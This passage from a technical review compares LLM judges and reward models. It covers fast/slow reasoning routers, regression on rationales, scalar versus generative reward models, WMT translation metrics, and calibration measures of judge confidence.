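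*REAL* doesn't show how much better this judge is than one that skips the rationale. Its "RAFT" row for Mistral, with a correlation of 0.556, matches TRACT's test with GPT-4 rationales, not the RAFT judge without rationales, which reached 0.623. Compared with 0.623, this judge's 0.679 would be a gain of 0.056, about twice TRACT's gain. This is a rough estimate, because the models were tuned differently in the two papers and the figures for TRACT itself differ by 0.018.

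### Reasoning only when unsure

If reasoning helps on only some texts, a judge could save time by scoring the others immediately. The two-speed model by Wu and colleagues works this way. They first trained Qwen3's fast mode, in which the first token is the verdict, on 20,000 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train the slow mode, which is switched on by the word "tie" at the end of the prompt. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and a reply in the wrong format −1. Training the slow mode changed the fast mode's accuracy by less than a point on every benchmark.

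The model decides whether to reason by computing two numbers from the probabilities of the first token:

$$C_I = |p(A) - p(B)|, \qquad C_T = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{v} \log p(v)$$

The sum runs over the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B". $C_I$ is low when the judge gives the two answers similar probabilities. $C_T$ is low when the judge gives some probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. The thresholds are the average values on training pairs that the model judged correctly, 0.642 for $C_I$ and 15.1 for $C_T$ in the 8-billion-parameter version. According to the paper's formula, the model reasons only when both $C_I$ and $C_T$ are below their thresholds. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, $C_I$ is 0.4, so the model reasons if $C_T$ is also below its threshold.

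The paper's measurements don't fit that rule. A model that reasons only when both numbers are low can't reason more often than one that checks either number alone with the same threshold, so it should save at least as many tokens. Yet on RewardBench the combined rule saved 39% of the tokens, compared with 58% for $C_I$ alone and 43% for $C_T$ alone. The other benchmarks show the same pattern. The figures would make sense if the model reasons whenever either number is low. It would be worth checking the code before trying to reproduce the method.

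The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter version, with accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Fast | Slow | Hybrid | Tokens saved by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% |

The hybrid is as accurate as the slow mode, but it saves the least time where reasoning takes longest. On JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, it answered immediately in only about 10% of cases. When the model handles one request at a time, a fast verdict takes 0.12 seconds and a slow one takes 27 seconds, so the slow cases still account for most of the total time.

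Fast and slow mode differ by 6.6 points on average. This is a fairer comparison than switching off reasoning, because the fast mode was trained to judge. However, it was trained on only 20,000 pairs, and more data might narrow the gap.

Wu and colleagues motivate their design by noting that generative models do better than scalar models on RM-Bench's hard pairs and worse on its easy ones. Their own model doesn't follow that pattern:

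| RM-Bench level | Fast | Slow | Hybrid | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79.4 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 25.1% |
| Normal | 80.1 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 18.6% |
| Hard | 81.5 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 23.3% |

Reasoning helped most on the easy pairs, by 10.1 points, and least on the hard ones, by 5.9. The labels are misleading here. RM-Bench counts a pair as hard if the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so the levels measure how easily style misleads a judge and not how much reasoning the question takes. The subject of the question is a much better guide:

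| Subject | Fast | Slow | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 82.7 | 83.9 | 1.2 |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 93.1 | 94.5 | 1.4 |
| Math (RM-Bench) | 75.7 | 89.4 | 13.7 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 64.9 | 75.8 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge (JudgeBench) | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |
| Reasoning (JudgeBench) | 58.6 | 77.6 | 19.0 |

This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, even though they used models without any judge training. Reasoning lowered the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy on knowledge questions from 63.6% to 58.0%. A judge that lacks a fact can't derive it by reasoning, and a long rationale gives it more chances to abandon a correct initial judgment.

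The first training stage was useful for reasoning too. It raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score on JudgeBench from 55.1% to 69.4%. Without it, this version often failed to give a definite verdict on the longest and hardest questions. It could still reason about answers, since it scored slightly higher on RM-Bench without the first stage (85.0% against 84.5%). With the first stage, the larger version improved by 1.7 to 4.8 points on all three benchmarks.

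Routing cases by the model's confidence works fairly well. The fast mode made 1,523 errors that reasoning would have corrected, and 1,459 of those cases were sent to the slow mode. But 61% of all cases were sent there, so a high share was to be expected. Wu and colleagues also calculate that a perfect router, which always chose whichever mode was right, would reach 90.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with the hybrid's 73.0%. Most of that gap is probably out of reach, because if the two modes' errors were unrelated, at least one mode would be right about 90% of the time by chance.

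### Reasoning-intensive regression

Pairwise verdicts don't show whether a reasoning judge can give precise scores. Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, chose three tasks that have numerical answers and need different amounts of reasoning:

- Given a wrong solution to a math problem, find how far into the text the first error comes, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Given two answers from systems that look up documents, predict the average preference of three people, from −2 to 2.
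- Grade a student's essay from 1 to 5.

One experiment compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both prompted to reason step by step, with NeoBERT, a 250-million-parameter model that reads text but doesn't generate it. NeoBERT had a linear regression head, and the whole model was trained on 100 or 500 examples.

One of their measures is the squared error divided by the variance of the correct scores, so that always guessing the average gives 1. The other is the concordance correlation, which equals 1 only if every prediction is exactly right:

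$$\text{CCC} = 1 - \frac{E[(\hat y - y)^2]}{(m-\hat m)^2 + s^2 + \hat s^2}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct scores, and $\hat m$ and $\hat s$ are those of the predictions. The denominator is the squared error expected if the predictions were unrelated to the correct scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure penalizes predictions that are consistently too high or too bunched together. The table gives the concordance with 500 examples, followed by the relative squared error.

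| Method | Math errors | Comparing answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoBERT with regression head | 0.06 / 1.01 | 0.10 / 1.02 | 0.65 / 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1, detailed prompt | 0.52 / 1.13 | 0.47 / 2.20 | 0.65 / 0.73 |
| GPT-5, detailed prompt | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.31 / 2.18 | 0.40 / 1.53 |
| MENTAT with GPT-4.1 | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.53 |
| MENTAT with GPT-5 | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.67 |

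On the math task, NeoBERT gave nearly every solution the same score, close to the average. The average is the best guess for a model that extracts nothing useful from the text, though Tchuindjo and Khattab describe this behavior as hacking the loss function. Squared error alone would not reveal the failure, because GPT-4.1 has a higher squared error than NeoBERT (1.13 against 1.01) even though it roughly locates many of the mistakes in the solutions.

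These results are weak evidence against regression heads in general. NeoBERT is much smaller than the judges in other experiments, and it read at most 1,024 tokens. It also needed more data. With 1,500 examples, its concordance on comparing answers rose from 0.10 to 0.66, higher than that of any GPT method in the table, and its squared error fell to 0.60. The paper doesn't report the same test for the math task, where a small model that can't follow the solution might not benefit from more examples.

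The GPT models, by contrast, interpreted the texts better, but 87% of their predictions ended in .0 or .5, and their squared error when comparing answers was twice that of guessing the average. Tchuindjo and Khattab's method, MENTAT, is meant to keep the reasoning while improving the scores. The model first scores training examples, then receives a large batch of its worst errors together and rewrites its own prompt. After three rounds, MENTAT keeps the best prompt. The model then scores each text three times, and a small neural network combines the three scores, along with their mean, spread, minimum and maximum, into a final score.

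The network mainly corrects the scale of the scores. When GPT-4.1 compared answers, the new prompt with a plain average of three scores gave a concordance of 0.51 and a relative squared error of 1.48. Replacing the average with the network raised the concordance only to 0.52 but cut the error to 0.80. On the math task with GPT-5, the network improved both measures, raising the concordance from 0.75 to 0.78 and cutting the error from 0.51 to 0.42.

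GPT-5, the stronger reasoner, did worse than GPT-4.1 at comparing answers and judging essays. Its comparison scores clustered around 0, and in more than half of cases all three runs gave the same number. Tchuindjo and Khattab suspect that it reasons too much about simple cases and gives noncommittal scores. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how much reasoning is best, but the result is consistent with the small or negative gains outside math and code in the Qwen3 experiments.

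### Heads that read a critique

Ankner and colleagues had a model write a critique of an answer, then used a reward head to produce a single score from the prompt, answer and critique. Compared with ordinary scalar models on the same backbones, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 for one with 70 billion. Written reasoning can therefore help even when the score itself isn't text. Using these scores to choose among several candidate answers also led to better choices. The researchers also tried averaging the rewards over several critiques of the same answer.

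Later versions differ mainly in where the training critiques come from. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* has the model write its own critiques, filters out the poor ones, and trains it to produce both critiques and rewards. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers answers about images and video, starts from critiques by human annotators. Training on the annotators' short notes brought little improvement, so the researchers used expanded versions.

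In *MM-RLHF*, the scoring head is trained on these human-based critiques but has to score from the model's own critiques at inference. TRACT's first-stage judge had the same mismatch, and its error on examples it had seen in training was five times as large with its own rationales as with the training rationales. Replacing score tokens with a scoring head does not reduce this problem, because both compute the score from an internal state that depends on the critique.

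### Regression on a finished judgment

TRACT, REAL, the two-speed model and the judges that score from a critique all require training the judge itself. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, leave the judge unchanged and fit a simple statistical model to its output. The judge writes a rationale $e$ and a score $b$, and the program takes an embedding $\phi(e)$, a vector that represents the rationale, from the judge's last layer. The simplest version is a linear regression on human scores:

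$$\hat{y} = \theta^{\top}\phi(e) + \alpha b + c$$

With $\theta = 0$, $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 0$, the regression outputs the judge's original score, so it can keep that score if the rationale adds no useful information. A second version predicts the probability of each score class. The other two predict which of two answers people prefer, one from a single rationale that compares both answers and the other from the difference between two separate rationales.

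On a set of summaries rated from 1 to 7, the linear regression, fitted to 859 human ratings, cut the squared error of the judge Prometheus 2 from 6.35 to 2.63. Fine-tuning the judge on the same ratings only reduced the error to 3.62 and took about ten times as long or more. At inference, computing the embedding adds about 25% to the time needed to generate the rationale.

Nearly all of the improvement in squared error comes from moving the scores to the right part of the scale. The Pearson correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.323, and rank correlation fell from 0.315 to 0.292. Fine-tuning did better on both, with 0.370 and 0.330. The squared error of a well-fitted linear prediction is about $(1-r^2)$ times the variance of the human ratings, which implies a variance of roughly 2.9. Always guessing the average rating would therefore have cut the error from 6.35 to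 about 2.9 without any judge. The improvement is useful for deciding whether a summary deserves a 5, but not for picking the better of two summaries.

The ranking results were better on some other datasets. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, the regression raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.295. On pairs in which a fluent answer hides a serious error, the version with two separate rationales raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%, compared with 72.3% after fine-tuning. This suggests that the rationales contained evidence of the errors that the judge's own scores didn't reflect. On Nectar, a larger set of pairs ranked by GPT-4, the same method reached 63.5%, below the 71.0% that Llama achieved by comparing the answers directly.

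The main comparisons don't include a regression on an embedding of the answer alone, without the judge's rationale. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of the useful information came from the judge's reasoning and how much was already in its internal state after reading the answer.

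## Comparisons of finished systems: reward models and translation metrics

Developers who need a judge usually pick a finished one, and public benchmarks are meant to help them choose. These benchmarks measure models that people use, which most of the controlled experiments don't. But two models on a leaderboard almost never differ only in output type. They also have different backbones, training data and prompts, and sometimes researchers counted their correct answers differently.

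### Scalar and generative reward models

The table gives accuracy (%) on three sets of answer pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compiled most of these figures for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, their report on a series of scalar reward models from the company Skywork AI. The last three rows come from Wu and colleagues.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
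| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 86.7 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| J1-Llama-70B | generative | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| EvalPlanner, Llama 3.3 70B | generative | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| Think Twice, 8B | generative | 91.0 | 85.0 | – |
| Uncertainty Router, 8B (2026) | scalar, with DeepSeek-R1 for unsure cases | 91.6 | 81.9 | – |
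| Fast-Slow, 8B, slow mode (2026) | generative | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

A scalar model leads on all three. Wu and colleagues describe their hybrid, which averages 84.3, as state of the art, but their comparison includes only the Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 and omits the Llama 3.1 version, which averages 89.7.

Some of the generative models' figures may not be comparable with the rest. J1-Llama-8B, a smaller relative of the J1 model in the table, gets 42.0% on JudgeBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its developers probably counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, a rule under which guessing would score 25%. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect the result. If the 60.0% for J1-Llama-70B comes from the stricter rule, the scalar models' lead on JudgeBench is smaller than it looks.

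Published figures can also differ for the same model. Skywork's older Llama 3.1 8B reward model scores 64.7% on RM-Bench in the Skywork report and 72.1% in Wu and colleagues' table. A gap of a few points between models from different papers therefore means little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a developer can probably now get better results by prompting a newer model than the table shows.

RewardBench has become a poor guide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested 31 open reward models and found that improvements from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably carry over to newer benchmarks. Of the 20 best models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data.

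### What 26 million pairs can buy

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has the same backbone as Wu and colleagues' model, so comparing the two is fairer than most comparisons. The Skywork model, which outputs a scalar, averages 83.2 on the three benchmarks without generating any text. Wu and colleagues' model averages 77.6 when it answers immediately and 84.2, one point above the Skywork model, when it reasons first. However, the Skywork model was trained on 26 million pairs, and Wu and colleagues' model on 20,000.

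The quality of those pairs mattered at least as much as their number. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from 40 million pairs, mostly public, and checked them in two stages. In the first, human annotators labeled a small set, and a panel of language models labeled more, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. After each of eight rounds, a program looked for new pairs resembling those the current reward model found difficult. If the model gave the correct answer a probability $p$ of being better, the program fetched

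$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

similar pairs. That is one pair for $p = 0.9$ and four for $p = 0.6$. In the second stage, which involved no people, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining millions of labels, and the panel judged many of the pairs on which a model disagreed with the label.

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The results also depended on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had guidelines, search engines and other language models, and had to check facts and run code, the average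 score rose to 74.2.

This suggests how data can make up for a missing rationale. The annotators looked things up, and the panel sampled several judgments and took a vote. The scalar model learned from conclusions that had taken far more work than one forward pass, so much of the reasoning took place before training. That should work best where new questions resemble old ones, and the JudgeBench results by subject fit this fairly well:

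| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork scalar model, Qwen3 8B | 70.1 | 67.3 | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| Skywork scalar model, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |

The scalar models do best on knowledge and well on math but fall behind on reasoning puzzles and code. The two rows for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, are close to a controlled experiment because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. More reasoning added 20 points on puzzles and 17 on code but only about 4 on knowledge and math. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern, except on math, when they switched reasoning on and off in one model. However, the subsets are small, and the coding subset has only 42 pairs.

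On RM-Bench, the scalar Qwen3 model's accuracy falls from 91.9% on the easy pairs to 70.1% on the hard ones, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Wu and colleagues' judge on the same backbone loses little or no accuracy on the hard pairs, with or without a rationale. Scalar models can also learn not to favor an answer for its style. Skywork's older Llama 3.1 8B model got 49.3% of the hard pairs right, and its newer one, with the same backbone and the same kind of head, got 86.5%.

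The choice of backbone also affects scores. With the same data and method, the Llama 3.1 8B version averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks and the Qwen3 8B version averages 79.3. This 6.5-point difference is larger than many of the gaps that people attribute to output type.

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the judge mostly has to pick the best of several answers. The scalar Qwen3 model scored 78.2 on it, and two prompted models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, scored 77.2 and 76.5. All three scored much lower on judging whether an answer followed precise instructions, with 49.1 for the scalar model, 55.3 for Gemini and 41.9 for Claude.

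Nobody has yet trained a reasoning judge on Skywork's 26 million pairs. Such a judge might score much higher than the scalar model, or the rationale might add little when the data are this good.

### Picking answers with the same backbone

Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models collects nine comparisons in which a scalar and a generative judge share a base model. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues ran four of them, and Khalifa and colleagues ran the other five. In most, a language model writes 8 to 32 answers to each problem, the judge picks one, and the researchers count how often that answer is correct. The generative judge did better in all nine, by 2.4 to 9 points. On a set of physics questions, for example, accuracy was 73% with the generative judge and 64% with the scalar one.

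This is better evidence for generative judges than any leaderboard, but it comes almost entirely from math, science and code, where reasoning helps most. Many of the numbers were also read off published charts. One of the smaller gains, from 30% to 33% on the AIME 2024 math competition, is about one problem out of 30.

According to the survey, generative judges also perform better on unfamiliar material. These nine comparisons barely support that, since the average gain was 4.7 points on tasks similar to the training data and 5.4 on the others.

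### Translation metrics

Machine translation is a good place to compare the two kinds of judge because both have competed for years at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), on new texts with new human ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan et al., 2025) describes Google's two entries for 2025.

MetricX-25 is a regression model built on Gemma 3 12B. Its developers let every token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, averaged the final states and added a regression head, then trained the model on human ratings from 2015 to 2023. WMT uses two rating methods. In one, experts mark errors, and the score is typically 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. In the other, they also give an overall score from 0 to 100. A line in the input specifies which kind of score to predict, and a single head learned both about as well as separate models did.

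Its main rivals write their scores. GEMBA-v2 is a prompted GPT-4.1 mini, and TASER uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The organizers also gave a dozen general-purpose models a standard prompt. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report how well each judge agreed with people, averaged over 14 language pairs:

| Judge | How it scores | Translation systems | Single segments |
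|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | generated score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with reference | reasoning, generated score | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | generated score | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | generated score | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | word similarity to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| MR7.2.1 (Gemma 3 27B) | generated scores | 0.760 | 0.467 |
| MetricX-25 | regression head | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | regression head | 0.681 | 0.524 |

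A reference is a human translation of the same text. GEMBA-v2 doesn't use one, so the last row is the fairest comparison for it.

Researchers often call these figures correlations, but both are measures of pairwise agreement. For each pair of translation systems, a statistical test gives a p-value for the difference in the human ratings and another for the difference in the judge's scores. The system-level figure is

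$$1 - \text{average of } |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{judge}}|$$

If human ratings strongly favor one system ($p = 0.02$) and the judge's scores favor it only weakly ($p = 0.30$), the pair counts as 0.72. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the judge ranks as people do, including ties. Two of the judge's scores count as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which the organizers fit to the data.

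Prompted models are clearly better at ranking whole systems, but on single segments GEMBA-v2 and MetricX-25 are almost equal and most general-purpose models do badly. Ties may be one reason. A control that reads only the source text has to give all translations of a passage the same score, so its segment-level result of 0.193 must be about the share of pairs that people tied. Claude 4's 0.352 is closer to that than to MetricX-25's 0.530. The tie threshold can turn small differences in a regression head's scores into ties, but it can't separate two translations that a prompted model scored 85. Averaging over many segments removes most of this problem, which would explain why the same models do so well on whole systems.

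The same trade-off appears within the Gemma 3 family. MR7.2.1 prompts the 27-billion-parameter version to write seven partial scores and then an overall score. It outperforms MetricX-25 at the system level but does worse at the segment level, even though its backbone is more than twice as large.

MetricX-25 did poorly on whole systems partly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which has little to do with its regression head. When Lavie and colleagues excluded those systems, MetricX-25 rose from 0.711 to 0.756 and GEMBA-v2 only from 0.811 to 0.819, narrowing the gap between them by more than a third. A fast, public regression metric is convenient to optimize against, and its scores then become less reliable for systems tuned this way.

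New material probably also hurt MetricX-25's performance. On the 2024 data used to choose its final version, it had scored 0.876 on whole systems, averaged over nine language pairs. The 2025 texts were longer and deliberately difficult, and the languages included Maasai and Bhojpuri. On the two language pairs without references, MetricX-25 scored 0.583 on whole systems and GEMBA-v2 scored 0.764, but their segment scores were again nearly equal (0.514 and 0.512).

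A single year's results don't support strong conclusions. YiSi-1 and chrF, which counts the letter sequences that a translation shares with the reference, led the segment ranking. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and have no full explanation for it.

Google's other entry, GemSpanEval, is a generative model based on Gemma 3 27B. It writes a JSON list of errors, giving the faulty words, type and severity of each. In one 2024 dataset, 21% of the marked errors were strings that occurred more than once in the translation, so the model also writes a few neighboring words to identify the right occurrence. A program could turn the list into a score by counting 1 for each minor error and 5 for each major one. But Google entered GemSpanEval only in the contest for finding errors, so there is no official comparison of such scores with those of MetricX-25.

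WMT (2026) again asked for a numerical score for each segment. One entry, described in *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), is a very simple prompted judge. GPT-5.4 scores up to 20 segments per request, with reasoning switched off and no explanation. Scoring the whole test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. During development, Garland and Berger dropped every prompt that did no better than two older trained metrics at separating good translations from bad ones, then chose the cheapest of the rest. *Hy-MT3* (2026) lists the findings of the 2026 contest with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". That suggests that small models did well, but they could be regression models or generative judges.

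### A test in online shopping

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model is right, but reward models are mostly used to train other models. In *SHE*, Jiao, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds in training a model to judge how relevant a product is to a customer's search on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. This model reasons in five steps, from interpreting the query to giving a final grade, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good steps.

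The measure was macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases for each relevance grade and then averages over the grades. It was 77.04 without a reward model. A scalar reward model raised it to 77.31, and a generative one raised it to 77.66.

The generative model scored 0.35 points higher, which is less than the standard error of about 0.37 points for an accuracy of 77% on the test's roughly 13,000 examples. The sampling errors partly cancel when both models are tested on the same examples, but a second training run could also shift the result. The team reports no repeated runs and doesn't give the scalar model's size or training data. The generative model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 30,000 examples with human judgments of each step, then with reinforcement learning on 13,000 more.

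### Why developers chose one or the other

Skywork AI chose scalar models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had compared several reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, and no modified loss beat the ordinary one on average, so they focused on data. They also used backbones of at most 8 billion parameters because larger ones cost more to train and are less practical to deploy.

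Google's translation team used a regression head to produce scores and a generative model to list errors. At Taobao, Jiao, Jin and colleagues used a generative reward model only for the first two steps, interpreting the query and the product, which have no fixed right answer. For the steps that check category and attributes, they compared the model's output with human labels, which were more accurate. They also disliked the scalar model because they couldn't tell why it gave a particular score, which made errors hard to diagnose.

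Taobao's customers don't wait for this reasoning, because the reward model runs only during training and the finished relevance model decodes only its first token, which contains the grade. This keeps 99% of responses under 400 milliseconds.

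## Calibration tests: how far each kind of confidence can be trusted

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark, say 80%, doesn't show which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. That requires a measure of confidence for each output. For a verdict, such as "answer A is better", confidence is the probability that the verdict is right. For a score, such as 3.65, it is the likely size of the error, which a judge can express as a standard deviation or an interval. A judge may give a high probability that one essay is better than another even when its likely error on each essay's score is more than a point.

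### Measuring calibration

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right verdicts, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

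Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.65, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The two groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the gaps, 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the example it is 0.2125. Confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated and would lower the score to 0.20. It would still be above zero because neither confidence is exactly 0 or 1.

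A model's confidence can also have an ECE of zero and still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that this happens when a model always reports its average accuracy. In the example, a constant confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of 0 but can't distinguish good verdicts from bad ones. Its Brier score of 0.21 is even slightly better than the overconfident judge's.

A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The judge in the example gets 0.62, and the constant confidence gets 0.5. Adjusting the confidences afterwards can lower the ECE, but it doesn't change the AUROC if their order stays the same.

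### Five sources and their costs

| Source of confidence | Extra work at inference | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Score-token probability | almost none | access to token probabilities |
| Confidence stated in words | a few output tokens | a suitable prompt |
| Agreement among $N$ samples | $N-1$ more complete runs | random sampling |
| Class probabilities from a head | almost none | scored training examples |
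| Bradley-Terry probability | one forward pass per answer | preference pairs for training |

Good calibration in one kind of confidence doesn't imply good calibration in another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry probability applies only to a pair, because a single reward has no meaning as a probability. The loss for pairs is a form of cross-entropy, so it favors probabilities that match how often each response is preferred. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared reward models with several kinds of uncertainty estimate and found an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench for the two model sizes examined. Smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident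 when their probabilities were further from 0.5.

### Token probabilities since PHUDGE

Deshwal and Chawla claimed, without offering measurements, that a score token's probability is a poor guide to confidence. Later tests mostly support the claim, at least for judges without special training.

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that the probabilities rose above 0.999 when the judge had to reply in JSON. With three Qwen3.5 judges of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the AUROC was only 0.32 to 0.49, so the judges were, if anything, more confident when wrong.

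*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares token probabilities with stated ones on 490 pairs of answers. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Where the token probability of answer A winning averaged 0.03, A won 31% of the time. The gap between predicted and actual win rates, averaged across bins with equal weight regardless of size, was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. But where the stated probabilities averaged 0.69, A won only 46% of the time.

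Written reasoning is one cause of the extreme values. The judge has usually written its conclusion before it gives the verdict, and the verdict token copies that conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* therefore rejects the token's probability as a measure of how close the decision was. But leaving out the reasoning doesn't always help. When the judge in that study had to answer with a single letter, each of the three verdict letters it didn't choose had a probability of less than one in 20 billion.

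Such probabilities are wrong at face value, but they can still be informative. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on one score for 83% of answers, but its score matched the human rating only 32% of the time. The relative sizes of the tiny remaining probabilities helped predict the human rating, and a model that used them produced narrower error intervals for Gemini than for two less overconfident judges.

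Training can also bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter model to assign probabilities to ordered levels of quality. Training lowered the model's ECE on RewardBench from 26.7% to 5.2% and raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 90.9%, an increase almost exactly as large as the fall in ECE. These figures would fit a model that stayed about 96% confident and became right more often, although they may not be directly comparable because the paper calculates the ECE on three broad tiers of quality.

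So the complaint holds for many prompted judges, but not for score tokens in general. None of these tests shows that a classification head with the same backbone, data and loss would be better calibrated.

### Confidence in words and by agreement

A judge can be asked to state its confidence even if a company hides the token probabilities, but small models tend to give the same high number each time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence in more than 90% of their answers to ordinary questions, whether the answers are right or wrong. In that study, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, which is the opposite of the result for the 490 pairs.

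*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, as a number without reasoning. Eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.414 (lower is better), while always replying "0.5" would have scored 0.25. Four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232. One judge failed to give a readable probability in 21% of cases, which can happen with any generated number.

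Developers can train models to state better-calibrated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) computes the squared error of each confidence token, from 0 to 100, and averages these errors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Like the averaged squared error for scores, this loss favors putting all the probability on one token, but here that is desirable because the model has to write a single number. If the model is right two-thirds of the time on a certain kind of question, the best token is 67.

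Confidence can also be calculated as an expected value, as scores can. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the model's confidence with "0." and averages the possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. This gives a finer value than the single digit the model would have written.

For agreement, the judge evaluates the same pair several times, and the confidence is the share of runs that produced the most common verdict. This reflects disagreement between rationales, but it measures only consistency, so a judge that wrongly prefers the same long-winded answer in all ten runs gets a confidence of 100%.

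Qi and colleagues instead extract confidence from the reasoning the judge has already written, which requires no additional calls to the judge. Their judge breaks its evaluation into smaller checks, and a program measures whether the checks support the verdict, by how wide a margin, and how well the evidence supports the checks. A logistic regression combines these three measurements. The AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 judges, whose token probabilities had performed worse than chance.

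### The linear-probe study

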